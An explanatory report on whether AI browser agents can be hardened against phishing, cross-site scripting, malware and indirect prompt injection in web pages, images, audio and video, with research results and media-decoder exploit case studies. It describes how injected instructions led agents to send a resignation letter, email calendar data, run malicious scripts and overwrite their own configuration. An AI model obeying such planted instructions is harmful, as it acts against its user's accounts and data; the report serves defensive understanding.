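# Can AI agents be hardened against phishing, cross-site scripting and malware carried by web content?

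## What happens when an AI agent reads a web page, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some content, takes an action through a tool such as a browser or an email account, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. The Frontier Model Forum says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term has no settled definition, and uses a working definition of "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" for a user.

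A browser agent is an AI agent that operates a web browser, often while logged in to its user's accounts. These agents are now ordinary consumer products. In January 2026, Google added one called auto browse to its Chrome browser for US subscribers to its two most expensive AI plans. In December it extended the feature to a cheaper plan in the United States and India, as McNeal reports in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (2026). Anthropic offers a similar Chrome extension that uses its model, Claude.

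These products read what strangers write and act with their user's authority, so anyone who can place content where the agent will read it can try to misuse that authority.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user wants a double room in Porto for two nights in May, for under €120 a night. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* suggests finding and booking accommodation as one use of the feature. The user types the request, Gemini (Google's model) shows a plan, and the user checks it and presses start.

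The browser now asks a hotel site's server for a page, and the server sends back bytes. Some of them are HTML, the language that describes a page's text and layout. Others are scripts, fonts, photographs and sometimes video. Before a person or a model can make much use of these bytes, software called a parser has to turn them into a page, picture, sound or video. (A parser for media is also called a decoder.) A browser contains many parsers because the web uses many formats.

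Next the model receives the page in a form chosen by the agent's developer. Some agents pass it text, either the HTML or the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers build for screen readers. Others pass it a screenshot, and some do both. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, lists visible text, HTML structure, accessibility data, rendered images and the sequence of interactions as separate routes of attack. The form matters to an attacker because white text on a white background is invisible to the user but readable in the HTML.

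Then the model chooses an action. According to OpenAI's developer guide to computer use, the application sends the model a task, and the model returns a list of actions, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing a word. The application performs them and sends back a new screenshot, and this repeats until the model stops requesting actions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends a variant in which the model writes a short script, so that a single turn can include several clicks. In both versions, the model only produces output, which other software turns into clicks.

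Finally the browser carries out the click, using the user's logins. Auto browse uses a model in Google's cloud, but the actions happen on the user's device, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026). The browser on that device already holds the cookies that websites use to recognise a returning customer. If the user allows it, Google's password manager will also sign the agent in to other sites without showing the model the password. In July 2026 Google gave the same abilities to Gemini Spark, an agent that keeps working after the user closes the laptop, according to Mangalam's *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords*. The hotel's server receives a request from a logged-in customer and has little basis for rejecting it.

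Google designed both products to hand control back to the user before a payment. This stop is a safeguard, which is a protection outside the model, such as a classifier, a permission rule or a confirmation step. If the user approves, the site sends a new page, which goes through the same steps and brings in more text written by other people.

### Who writes the page

A hotel page usually has many authors, even though it looks like the work of one. The booking company writes the main page, the hotelier writes the room description and former guests write the reviews. An advertising network fills a box at the side with material from whoever bought the space, often using an iframe, which embeds a page from one site in a page from another. If the agent then opens the user's inbox to find a confirmation code, it may also read emails sent by anyone who knows the user's address.

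Writing for Chrome's security team, Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that attacks on the agent can come from malicious sites, third-party iframes and user reviews. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's own browser agent, gives a longer list that includes attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media posts.

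This undermines the most obvious remedy, which is to keep the agent on reputable sites. Eric Lawrence works on SmartScreen, the Microsoft service that blocks known phishing and malware sites. In text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, Lawrence argues that blocking bad sites is worth doing, but that the set of bad sites grows by the second. Lawrence adds that a list of good sites also fails, because many of them carry comments, advertisements and snippets of text from elsewhere. *IPI-proxy* (2026), which presents a tool for testing web-browsing agents, makes the same point about companies' lists of approved sites. Any wiki page, comment field or third-party widget on an approved domain becomes a way in once an attacker can write to it.

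*SPIDES* (2026) cites a 2025 demonstration by Chaikin and Sahib on a real browser agent product. Instructions in comments on Reddit, which most people would consider an ordinary website, led the agent to give away sensitive data from its user's logged-in sessions.

### Phishing, cross-site scripting, malware and prompt injection

In security research, the payload is the part of a piece of content that carries out the attack. Its contents depend on what the attacker wants to exploit.

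Phishing exploits a reader's judgement. The attacker sends a message or sets up a site that poses as a trusted party, usually to obtain passwords or money. For example, a traveller gets a fake hotel email about a failed card payment, follows the link to a copy of the booking site, and types in a password. All the software has worked as designed. Phishing is one form of social engineering, which means deceiving a person or an agent into acting against its own interest or its user's. The definition includes agents because a browser agent that lands on the copied site also has to decide whether to sign in.

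Cross-site scripting (XSS) can work without fooling any reader. Suppose the booking site lets guests post reviews, and its developers forgot to strip code out of them. An attacker posts a review containing a script. The site serves that review to every later visitor, and the script runs in each visitor's browser with the booking site's privileges, so it can read the visitor's reservations or send requests in the visitor's name. The same-origin policy, a browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data, doesn't prevent this because the script comes from the booking site itself, which the browser trusts.

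Malware is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on, for instance by copying saved passwords or encrypting files for ransom. It often gets in by deception, as when someone opens a "booking confirmation" that is really a program. It can also get in through a flaw in a parser, as when a malformed image file makes the decoder run the attacker's code. An attack that works when the device receives or processes a file, without any action by the user, is called a zero-click exploit. Browser makers limit the damage by running much of the parsing software in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach if an attacker takes it over.

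Prompt injection is text, image or sound in content an agent reads that the agent takes as an instruction. It is "indirect" when it comes from a third party rather than the user. The attack works by confusing the model about who is instructing it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. OpenAI found a more serious case using an automated attacker it had trained to look for such weaknesses. The attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation on the user's behalf.

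These attacks run into one another. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation describe test scenarios in which injected text directed an agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address, or to send a personalised phishing email to everyone its user was due to meet. The agent, which ran on a Claude model from October 2024, frequently complied. So a prompt injection can be how malware arrives, or how phishing spreads. (CAISI's name for the attack is "agent hijacking". In 2025 it treated hijacking as one type of indirect prompt injection; by 2026 CAISI was using the two names for the same thing.)

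Phishing an agent is also hard to distinguish from prompt injection. An attacker can use a page to deceive an agent about a fact, such as who owns a sign-in form, without giving it any instructions. *LoginTrap* has "phishing-style" prompt injection in its full title, which suggests that the categories overlap.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

The model behind the booking agent receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page as one long sequence, which CAISI calls "a unified input". Software splits the text into tokens, short chunks that the model handles as numbers, and the model computes a likely next token from everything so far. Developers mark where the outside content begins and train models to give priority to instructions from the developer and the user. But the marks are also part of the input, and the priority is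 only a tendency learned in training. No mechanism inside the model stops a sentence in a guest review from steering the output as a sentence from the user would.

Older computer systems also mixed data with instructions. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more data than a program has room for, and the machine ends up treating some of it as code. About twenty years ago, processor makers added a feature that separates the two more clearly. According to Lawrence's text/plain post, web pages repeated the design by carrying text and scripts together, which makes XSS possible, and browser makers have been adding protections ever since. In SQL injection, something a visitor types into a form becomes part of a command to the database. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), an essay by the security writer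 Bruce Schneier, traces many of computing's vulnerabilities to this mixing of data with commands and puts prompt injection in the same family.

David C agrees that prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that the same fix will work. A database engine treats commands and data differently, so programmers can use a parameterised query, which sets the command in advance and prevents the visitor's text from becoming part of it. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction between commands and data to enforce. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

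The post proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges manages to use for their own ends. Engineers could fix the classical ones, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. Lawrence admits to not knowing whether anyone could build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. The two positions are compatible. The old parallel explains the cause well, and the warning about the fix looks right for the models in use today, but neither author shows that no future design could restore the separation.

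The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually a user typing malicious instructions into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that once an application fetches text for a model, a person with no access to the application can plant instructions in that text. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and small applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the page open beside it in the browser, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the visitor couldn't see them. The paper distinguishes passive delivery, where the text stays on a page until something retrieves it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for instance by email. It also compares processing untrusted text to running untrusted code.

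Bing Chat in 2023 could do little beyond search and talk. Later studies, reviewed in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), tested agents on tasks on realistic websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) points out that malicious content can do more harm when an agent can act, because it can trigger actions and expose private data as well as bias an answer. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate is more informative when the attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises them in response to how the target or its defence behaves, and when it is compared with a human baseline, which is how often people fall for a comparable attack.

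### Two interpreters

Two pieces of software have to interpret the hotel page's video tour of the room before the agent can use it. The decoder turns the bytes into frames and sound, and the model turns the frames, or a transcript of the sound, into an action. An attacker can target either the decoder or the model.

An attack on the parser uses the structure of a video file to exploit a bug, even if the footage shows only an ordinary bedroom. The software's maker can fix the bug with an update. A person who opens the same file in the same browser runs the same risk. The damage may occur before the model receives any frames, in which case better judgement by the model would not have prevented it.

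An attack on the model works through the meaning of the content, even when the parser has reproduced that content faithfully. It doesn't require a bug in the decoder, so updating the decoder won't fix the problem. Phishing works the same way, whether the reader is a person or a model. XSS works through the browser's interpretation of the page, though it fits that category a little awkwardly because the browser runs the script correctly and the error was in the website that served it.

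The model also has more power than a decoder. *MUZZLE* (2026), a study that automatically attacks web agents to find their weaknesses, observes that in both browser extensions and agents with a built-in browser, the same model reads the untrusted page and controls what happens next. A decoder doesn't control the agent's actions. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed decoder usually still has to escape the sandbox to reach the user's bookings or email, whereas the model already acts under the user's logins.

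## How can a harmless video or picture carry an attack?

Any picture, recording or film gives an attacker the same two targets as the hotel's video tour, the decoder and the model. That leads to a general argument:

1. People call content harmless because of what it shows.
2. Before an agent can use the content, software has to decode it and a model has to interpret it.
3. An attacker can make either step do what the attacker wants.
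4. So a check on subject matter does not show that the content is safe to process.

Premise 1 describes how platforms sort uploads. *We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents*, a blog post whose author built an attack on agents that choose between images, says that platforms check a product photo for explicit content and perhaps for duplicates, but that nobody checks how a model will represent it. The post covers only attacks on how a model interprets an image, not attacks that exploit flaws in decoders. Some services also scan files for known malware, but these scans examine the file's data and ignore what the picture or video shows.

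Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but it omits that the software between the file and the model often does more than decode. It may shrink a picture, transcribe speech or pick out a few frames of a video. In Cui, Shang and colleagues' *FCMBench-Video* (2026), a test of how well models read filmed documents, several models received two frames per second and one received a single frame every two seconds. Phones usually record at least 30 frames per second. The user and the model may therefore see rather different versions of the same video.

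### One cooking video, three properties

A video can have harmful subject matter, a deceptive purpose or malformed data, and any one of these can occur without the other two, though discussions of dangerous content often conflate them. For example, a video about onion soup can contain malformed data.

Suppose the cook accurately demonstrates how to poison a guest. The subject is harmful, and a platform should remove the video. But the cook isn't deceiving the viewer and the file follows its format exactly, so an agent could play the video, describe it and report it without endangering its user's accounts.

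The recipe may be innocent and the file sound, but the uploader may have added a caption addressed to AI assistants, or a link to a fake cookware shop that collects passwords. A moderator looking for violence or nudity will let this version through, and the decoder will reproduce the deceptive caption or link exactly.

Finally, a video of an honest cook making a good soup might come in a file that breaks the rules of its format. The download may have been interrupted, or an attacker may have altered the bytes to trigger a flaw in the decoder, perhaps without the cook's knowledge. Watching the video would not show which had happened.

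A moderator can judge what a picture or video shows, and software can check whether the file follows the rules of its format. A deceptive purpose is harder to detect because it depends on who reads the file and what that reader can do. The caption addressed to assistants means little to a person, but an agent with a shopping account may treat it as an order. The same blog post describes a real case, which it credits to the security company CrowdStrike and the *New York Times*. A job applicant hid 120 lines of instructions in a headshot's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture, and a hiring platform's agent followed them.

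### Instructions hidden in pictures

A model receives a picture as numbers, so small changes to the pixels can alter what the model reads while barely altering what a person sees. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that used changes of this kind to blend instructions into images and sounds, targeting two small open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. When a user asked about the altered file, the model might produce a phishing message, or follow the attacker's instruction for the rest of the conversation while still answering questions about the content correctly.

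These were proofs of concept. The team reported no success rates, as *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) points out, and needed full access to each model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The team also tried writing the instruction on the picture or speaking it in the recording, but that didn't work on either model.

Two years later, in *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on agents that could take actions. The agents used Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models to operate a Windows computer from screenshots. The researchers altered an image that filled about a seventh of the screen and placed it either in the desktop background or in a post on the social network Bluesky. When the agent's screenshot captured the image, the model wrote a short program that overloaded the computer's memory or opened a pornographic website.

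An image prepared for one screen failed on every other screen. When tested on new tasks and screens, images prepared across a dozen of each worked every time at the model's most predictable setting and 75% to 90% of the time when its output was more random. One image worked on all three Llama models it was prepared for but largely failed on a fourth.

Aichberger and colleagues recommended that users avoid such agents for now or run them only in a controlled environment, such as a virtual machine with no sensitive data. They suggested that developers add a separate checker that reads only the user's request and the agent's next action, so that the picture can't influence the checker.

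It is less clear whether hidden instructions work on closed commercial models, whose weights an attacker can't inspect. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported better results than earlier methods with nearly invisible changes. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) retested that method and found that it succeeded at most 10% of the time on any model. The retest was harder because the model had to disclose specific private data or make an exact tool call, whereas the original study used image-understanding tasks. On this evidence, invisible instructions are mainly a danger to agents built on models with public weights.

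### Instructions in plain view

Chen and colleagues had far more success with visible text. They added one readable line to a scanned document and asked the model an ordinary question about it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the attacker's arguments. The attack succeeded in 47% of cases on GPT-5.5, 47% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0% to 18% for earlier methods on the same models. Visible text had failed on LLaVA in 2023, and it probably works now partly because newer models read text in images much better.

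Reaching the 47% success rates took up to 1,600 attempts per image, with a second model revising the wording. Without that revision, phrasings reused from earlier successes worked only 6% of the time on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But an attacker can do some of this work in advance, because images tuned against Claude Opus 4.7 alone still worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

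Two other details limit how far the result applies to browser agents. The researchers put the picture in the user's message, whereas an agent may receive a screenshot as tool output. They expect the attack to work less well in that case, because developers train models to give tool output less authority, but they didn't test it. Also, when the text nearly matched the colour of the page, success fell to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so a person looking at the document could have noticed the line that fooled those two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro still complied 77% of the time.

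The team also tested a complete agent, OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can connect to a public chat channel. OpenClaw wraps messages from strangers in warnings about prompt injection. In a simulation of it, text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text combined with a picture succeeded 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. The agent overwrote one of its own configuration files, which it would load as trusted instructions the next time it started. The researchers then used one of the pictures and a text message to make a real OpenClaw agent download and run a malicious script.

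### Does re-encoding the file help?

One defence is to re-encode every file, which means decoding it and saving the result as a new file. This may well remove malformed data, since the new file contains only what the encoder wrote, but a decoder still has to open the original. Re-encoding doesn't remove a deceptive message in the picture, because it is meant to preserve the picture.

Chen and colleagues found that saving their images as low-quality JPEGs cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 21% on GPT-5.5, from 47% to 24% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 65% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Halving the resolution and then enlarging the images again cut the rates to 4%, 25% and 57% respectively. The researchers did not design the images to withstand these defences, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

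Fine changes to pixels should be more fragile than readable text. Aichberger and colleagues expect recompression, cropping and blurring to partly suppress such changes, but also to make the agent worse at reading its own screen. The blog post reports less encouraging results for an attack called TRAP, which contains no instruction. It alters a product photo so that a model associates it more strongly with an idea such as luxury, and an agent choosing between products then picks that product. TRAP succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on five open models and 63% on GPT-4o, an older closed model. Adding random noise to the pictures hardly changed the rate. Success was lower on a simulated shopping page.

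*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images that look innocent at full size and show an instruction only after the system shrinks them for the model. The method worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, Gemini's command-line tool and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on the agent product Genspark. In the command-line tool, which was set to approve every action without asking, one picture led the agent to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. Vertex AI Studio, a Google product for developers, showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one.

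This file needs no malformed data. The instruction appears when ordinary software shrinks the image, so decoding and interpretation are less separate than premise 2 suggests. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users exactly what the model will receive. It puts more weight on requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a later talk on the work at Black Hat Europe (2025), extends the concern to audio processing.

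### Sound and video

Research on sound and video is thinner. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide a rare comparison across media in *Erase the Injected Region*. They inserted instructions as a block of text beside a picture, synthetic speech within a recording, and a clip of text within a video. The instructions asked for a harmless random string of characters. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-Omni with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction at least partly, and how often it answered the user's own question correctly with and without the attack.

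| Medium | Followed, 3B | Followed, 7B | Correct answers, 3B: clean / attacked | Correct answers, 7B: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 5% | 9% | 52% / 43% | 59% / 47% |
| Sound | 18% | 12% | 61% / 26% | 67% / 32% |
| Video | 29% | 19% | 38% / 20% | 38% / 27% |

On sound, the smaller model followed the instruction 18% of the time, but its correct answers fell by 35 percentage points, so measuring only whether the attacker's goal succeeds would miss much of the damage. The tasks differed between media, so the table doesn't establish that video is inherently the riskiest. Further training reduced the rate at which the models followed the instruction to zero in all six cases, though Hong and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks.

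Larger models also vary widely in how well they resist attacks in video. Cui and colleagues tested nine models on videos like those a lender might receive, in which a customer holds documents up to a camera. They added a two-second clip to some videos, showing another sheet of paper that told the model to disregard the documents and approve the application. This changed the decision in 0.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, 0.4% on English videos, but its rate on Chinese videos was 12%. When the researchers asked it to write an analysis before deciding, those rates rose to 9% and 45%. For most of the other models, writing an analysis first lowered the rate.

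Cui and colleagues call this a stress test rather than a pure measure of robustness. The instruction always came last, so a model may have complied partly because it gives more weight to what it saw most recently. Anyone watching would also have seen the sheet of paper.

A person may be present during an audio attack and still miss it. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played instructions in the background while a user was speaking to an agent. Some were inaudible, some resembled noise, and others were hard-to-follow speech. Volunteers found some of the instructions difficult to notice or understand. They tested 11 agents with simulated tools, and Gemini 3 Pro followed the background instruction in 69% of cases on average. Selected attacks also worked on a commercial phone with a built-in agent.

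This attack came from the surroundings rather than a file, so the result bears only indirectly on web content, but it does show that having the user listen in is a weak safeguard. Liu and colleagues propose software that separates overlapping sounds and checks whether the instruction comes from the same speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms when many people were talking.

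### Would plain text be safer?

An agent that accepted only plain text would avoid media decoders but remain open to persuasion. For a video, the plain text is a transcript, and *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes attacks in which altered YouTube transcripts carried the instructions. Google DeepMind researchers, whose classification is summarised in SC Media's *AI agent compromise via illicit web content detailed*, distinguish commands hidden in a page's code or metadata from wording that exploits an agent's biases. Reducing a page to its visible text would remove many of the hidden commands but leave the persuasive wording.

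Models may even follow instructions most readily when they come as text. *Render Before Reading* (2026) argues that models learn to follow instructions almost entirely through text, and proposes turning untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. Chen and colleagues also think that models may be more inclined to treat words in a picture as data rather than instructions. Yet their attacks on scanned documents worked entirely through pictures, so the tendency can't be strong enough to rely on. A text-only rule usefully reduces the number of programs that an attacker can target, but the model may still be deceived by the text it reads.

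### What a passed check is worth

Premise 3 holds if attackers can use either of its two routes. The studies of pictures, sound and video are enough to establish that attackers can steer how a model interprets what it receives. Attacks on the software that decodes these files would support the conclusion even if models were perfectly resistant to such steering.

This conclusion doesn't imply that most cooking videos are dangerous or that moderation is pointless. Subject matter might even be a weak clue to an attack, if attackers favoured certain kinds of site. But attackers choose the subject, and they will use a harmless one, such as cooking, if it gets through.

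Checks for prompt injection can have a similar blind spot. According to *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), the classifiers and filters companies use against injected instructions examine text but not the pixels of an accompanying image. A picture could therefore pass both a moderation check and an injection check even though neither tested for the attack.

Refusing all outside content would close both routes, but a booking agent can't compare rooms without reading what hoteliers have written. Milder defences also make a model less useful. Hong and colleagues tested an existing defence called ARGUS on recordings with injected speech. It stopped nearly every attack on the smaller model, but that model then answered only 33% of users' questions correctly, compared with 61% on clean recordings without any defence. Adding noise to every recording stopped all the attacks but reduced correct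 answers on clean recordings from 61% to 35%.

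## Can opening a media file compromise the machine an agent runs on?

A media file can compromise the machine that opens it. Spyware companies have taken over fully updated phones by sending pictures that the owners never opened. In early 2026, a similar flaw became public in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers.

### Why media parsers fail

Media formats compress pictures and sound into as few bytes as possible, and a parser has to reverse the process. The formats are complicated, and over the years they gain features that hardly anyone uses but parsers still support. Every feature adds code that may contain mistakes.

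A file also contains numbers that describe its contents, such as the width of a picture or the length of the next block of data. Whoever made the file chose those numbers, and they may be false. If a parser reserves memory based on one number and then writes more data than fits, it causes a buffer overflow. Often the program just crashes, but a carefully planned file may make it run the attacker's code.

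Most older decoders are written in C or C++, which are fast but leave it to the programmer to check that each write stays within the reserved memory. A memory-safe language such as Rust adds the checks itself, so the same mistake usually causes an error or a crash instead of a takeover.

All this matters more because software often opens files without anyone deciding to. Phones prepare previews of pictures as messages arrive, and browsers decode the images on a page as it loads.

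### Attacks on phones

The most detailed public account of a media exploit concerns FORCEDENTRY, which the Israeli spyware company NSO Group used against iPhones. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered it on a Saudi activist's phone and found that it also worked on Macs and Apple Watches. Beer and Groß (2021) analyzed it for Google's Project Zero team, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software.

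The attack used a feature that made animated GIFs loop endlessly in Apple's iMessage app. To make them loop, the phone created an altered copy of each incoming GIF before showing the message. The copying software ignored the file's name and guessed the format from the contents, so a file with a GIF's name could reach more than 20 image decoders, some of them for very obscure formats. Beer and Groß think this probably exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of code to anyone who knew the target's phone number.

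NSO used a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a late-1990s format for compressing black-and-white scans. The decoder miscalculated a size and reserved too little memory. NSO exploited the error with more than 70,000 drawing commands, which together worked as a small computer inside the decoder.

In 2020, Apple introduced BlastDoor, a sandbox for incoming messages. The Record's *Apple releases patches for NSO Group's ForcedEntry zero-day* (2021) reports that Citizen Lab believed NSO had developed FORCEDENTRY specifically to get past it. The GIF-copying step ran outside BlastDoor, so the exploit did not have to break it. The exploit instead escaped from that step's own sandbox.

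Apple had several defences against the zero-click exploit, although Beer and Groß's description of such an exploit as "a weapon against which there is no defense" is fair from the phone owner's point of view. Citizen Lab reported its findings on 7 September 2021, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Citizen Lab discovers iMessage vulnerability on Saudi activist's phone infected with Pegasus* (2021), and Apple released a fix six days later. Within another six weeks, Apple had moved GIF decoding inside BlastDoor on its newest system and cut the number of formats the copying step accepted on the older one.

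Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later NSO exploit that also arrived as an image in iMessage, this time in WebP, a format common on websites. Simply rejecting malformed files may not stop such an attack, because the decoder rejected the BLASTPASS image only after writing outside its memory.

The WebP flaw, CVE-2023-4863, was in libwebp, Google's free library for the format. Chrome, Firefox and many other programs included the same library, so the flaw also endangered people whose browsers loaded a malicious image. The table lists these two cases with other well-known ones.

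| Case | File | Click needed? | Who was exposed | Used in real attacks? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagefright, 2015 | Video | No, if it came by multimedia message | Most Android users, by one estimate 950 million devices | None known when it became public | Google fixed its code within days; many phones waited months or never got the update |
| FORCEDENTRY, 2021 | JBIG2 image in a PDF | No | Users of iPhones, Macs and Apple Watches | Yes, from at least February 2021 | Six days after the report |
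| libwebp, 2023 | WebP image | No | Users of iPhones, major browsers and other programs with the library | Yes | Apple and Chrome: within about a week of the report |
| Samsung audio, public in January 2025 | Monkey's Audio recording | No | Owners of Galaxy S23 and S24 phones | None known | About three months after the report |
| Apple audio, April 2025 | Audio stream in a media file | Apple did not say | Users of iPhones, Macs and other Apple devices | Yes, against selected people | 16 April 2025; report date not public |
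| Samsung images, April 2025 | DNG photograph | Probably not | Owners of several Galaxy models | Yes, from mid-2024 | About nine months after the earliest known attack file |
| Apple images, August 2025 | DNG photograph | Apparently not | Users of iPhones, iPads and Macs | Yes, against selected people | 20 August 2025; report date not public |

The Samsung audio flaw is the closest to an agent's situation. Google's messaging app transcribed incoming voice messages automatically, so the phone decoded a recording before the owner opened it. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero found the flaw before any known attacker did.

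The attackers who used these flaws targeted small numbers of chosen people, and Beer and Groß rank FORCEDENTRY among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen. So these cases don't suggest that ordinary users or agents often encounter such files. They do show that even a quickly written fix can arrive late. Apple fixed the FORCEDENTRY flaw in six days, but by then NSO had been using it for about seven months. Google's Stagefright fix was slow to reach users because phone makers had to adapt and distribute it. Google began issuing monthly security updates that August.

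### What changes for agents

The machine at risk is the one that decodes the file. When a browser agent works from screenshots, the browser's decoders are exposed because they process the page's media to draw it. The model's server receives a new image made by the browser, so malformed bytes in the original shouldn't reach it. If the agent passes on the original file, or a link for the server to fetch, the server's own decoders must process untrusted data. A company that offers an agent to the public decodes many such files, and an attacker who takes over one of its servers may reach many customers' requests.

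The vLLM flaw shows that AI servers can have this weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, appeared on 2 February and covers vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. An attacker could combine two errors to run code on the server. The first was that vLLM responded to invalid images with an error message that disclosed where the program kept some of its data in memory. Operating systems randomise such locations to make exploits unreliable, and the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker would need from 4 billion to about eight. The second error was in a decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format in the media libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg.

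Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* describes an attack that starts with a link to a specially made video. Red Hat, which distributes open-source software to companies, rates the flaw critical because the attacker doesn't need to log in and no user has to do anything. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) includes an assessment from 3 February that attackers could automate the exploit, but that there was no sign of anyone using it. If a server accepts requests only from a company's own agent, an outsider would also need that agent to pass along the file or link.

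Training the model would not have fixed this vulnerability, because the model isn't involved in the decoding. Training might help an agent avoid some malicious files, for example by making it less likely to open unfamiliar links, but it would do little against a picture in a booking site's photo gallery, which the browser loads without input from the model.

### Defences for decoders

One defence is to run decoders in a sandbox, as browsers do. After Stagefright, Google split Android's media software into separate processes, each with fewer privileges. FORCEDENTRY showed that a sandbox doesn't protect against a file that another program decodes outside it, and that a well-funded attacker may find a way out. But escaping generally requires another flaw, which makes the attack more expensive. On an agent's server, a sandboxed process could decode each file and pass on only plain pixels or sound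 samples, so that no later program would have to parse the original file.

Accepting fewer formats takes less work. A hotel-booking agent has no use for JBIG2 and probably none for JPEG 2000. But developers tend to install general-purpose media libraries, which include decoders for formats the developers never think about. Filtering by file name won't help either, as Apple's experience with GIFs showed. The server has to identify each file's format from its contents and switch off every decoder it doesn't need.

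Memory-safe languages address the cause by preventing memory errors. Google reports that these errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in such languages. Those figures cover the whole operating system, so they are only indirect evidence about decoders. A closer example is WhatsApp, which began checking after Stagefright whether incoming media files followed the rules of their formats, and has since rewritten the checking software in Rust. However, replacing every old decoder would take many years, and a memory-safe program can still contain other kinds of errors.

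Developers look for the remaining flaws by fuzzing, or automatically feeding a program huge numbers of malformed files and watching for crashes. By 2025 OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had helped find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. But fuzzing can miss a flaw for years, as it did with the one in libwebp that NSO used. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

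An operator can also give each task a disposable machine, usually a virtual one, and delete it afterwards. An attacker who takes over the machine loses control of it when the task ends, and has to break out of the virtual machine to reach another customer's work. But anything the agent can reach during the task, such as a logged-in email account, is still exposed.

Patching removes the particular flaw. The operator of an AI server can install a new version of vLLM on the day it comes out, without having to wait for a manufacturer as Android phone owners did in 2015. But a defender still has to find the flaw, preferably before an attacker does, and AI has changed how quickly both can search.

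### AI models as bug-finders

VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code. These included flaws in GhostScript, which interprets PDFs and similar documents, and CGIF, a library for GIFs. VentureBeat compares the total with the 75 previously unknown flaws that Google saw attackers exploit across the industry in 2024. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the first figure counts flaws found and the second counts flaws exploited, and attackers probably never exploit most flaws.

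Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser shows that finding a flaw is different from exploiting it. In two weeks, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. But in several hundred attempts to write an exploit, the model succeeded only twice, in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times.

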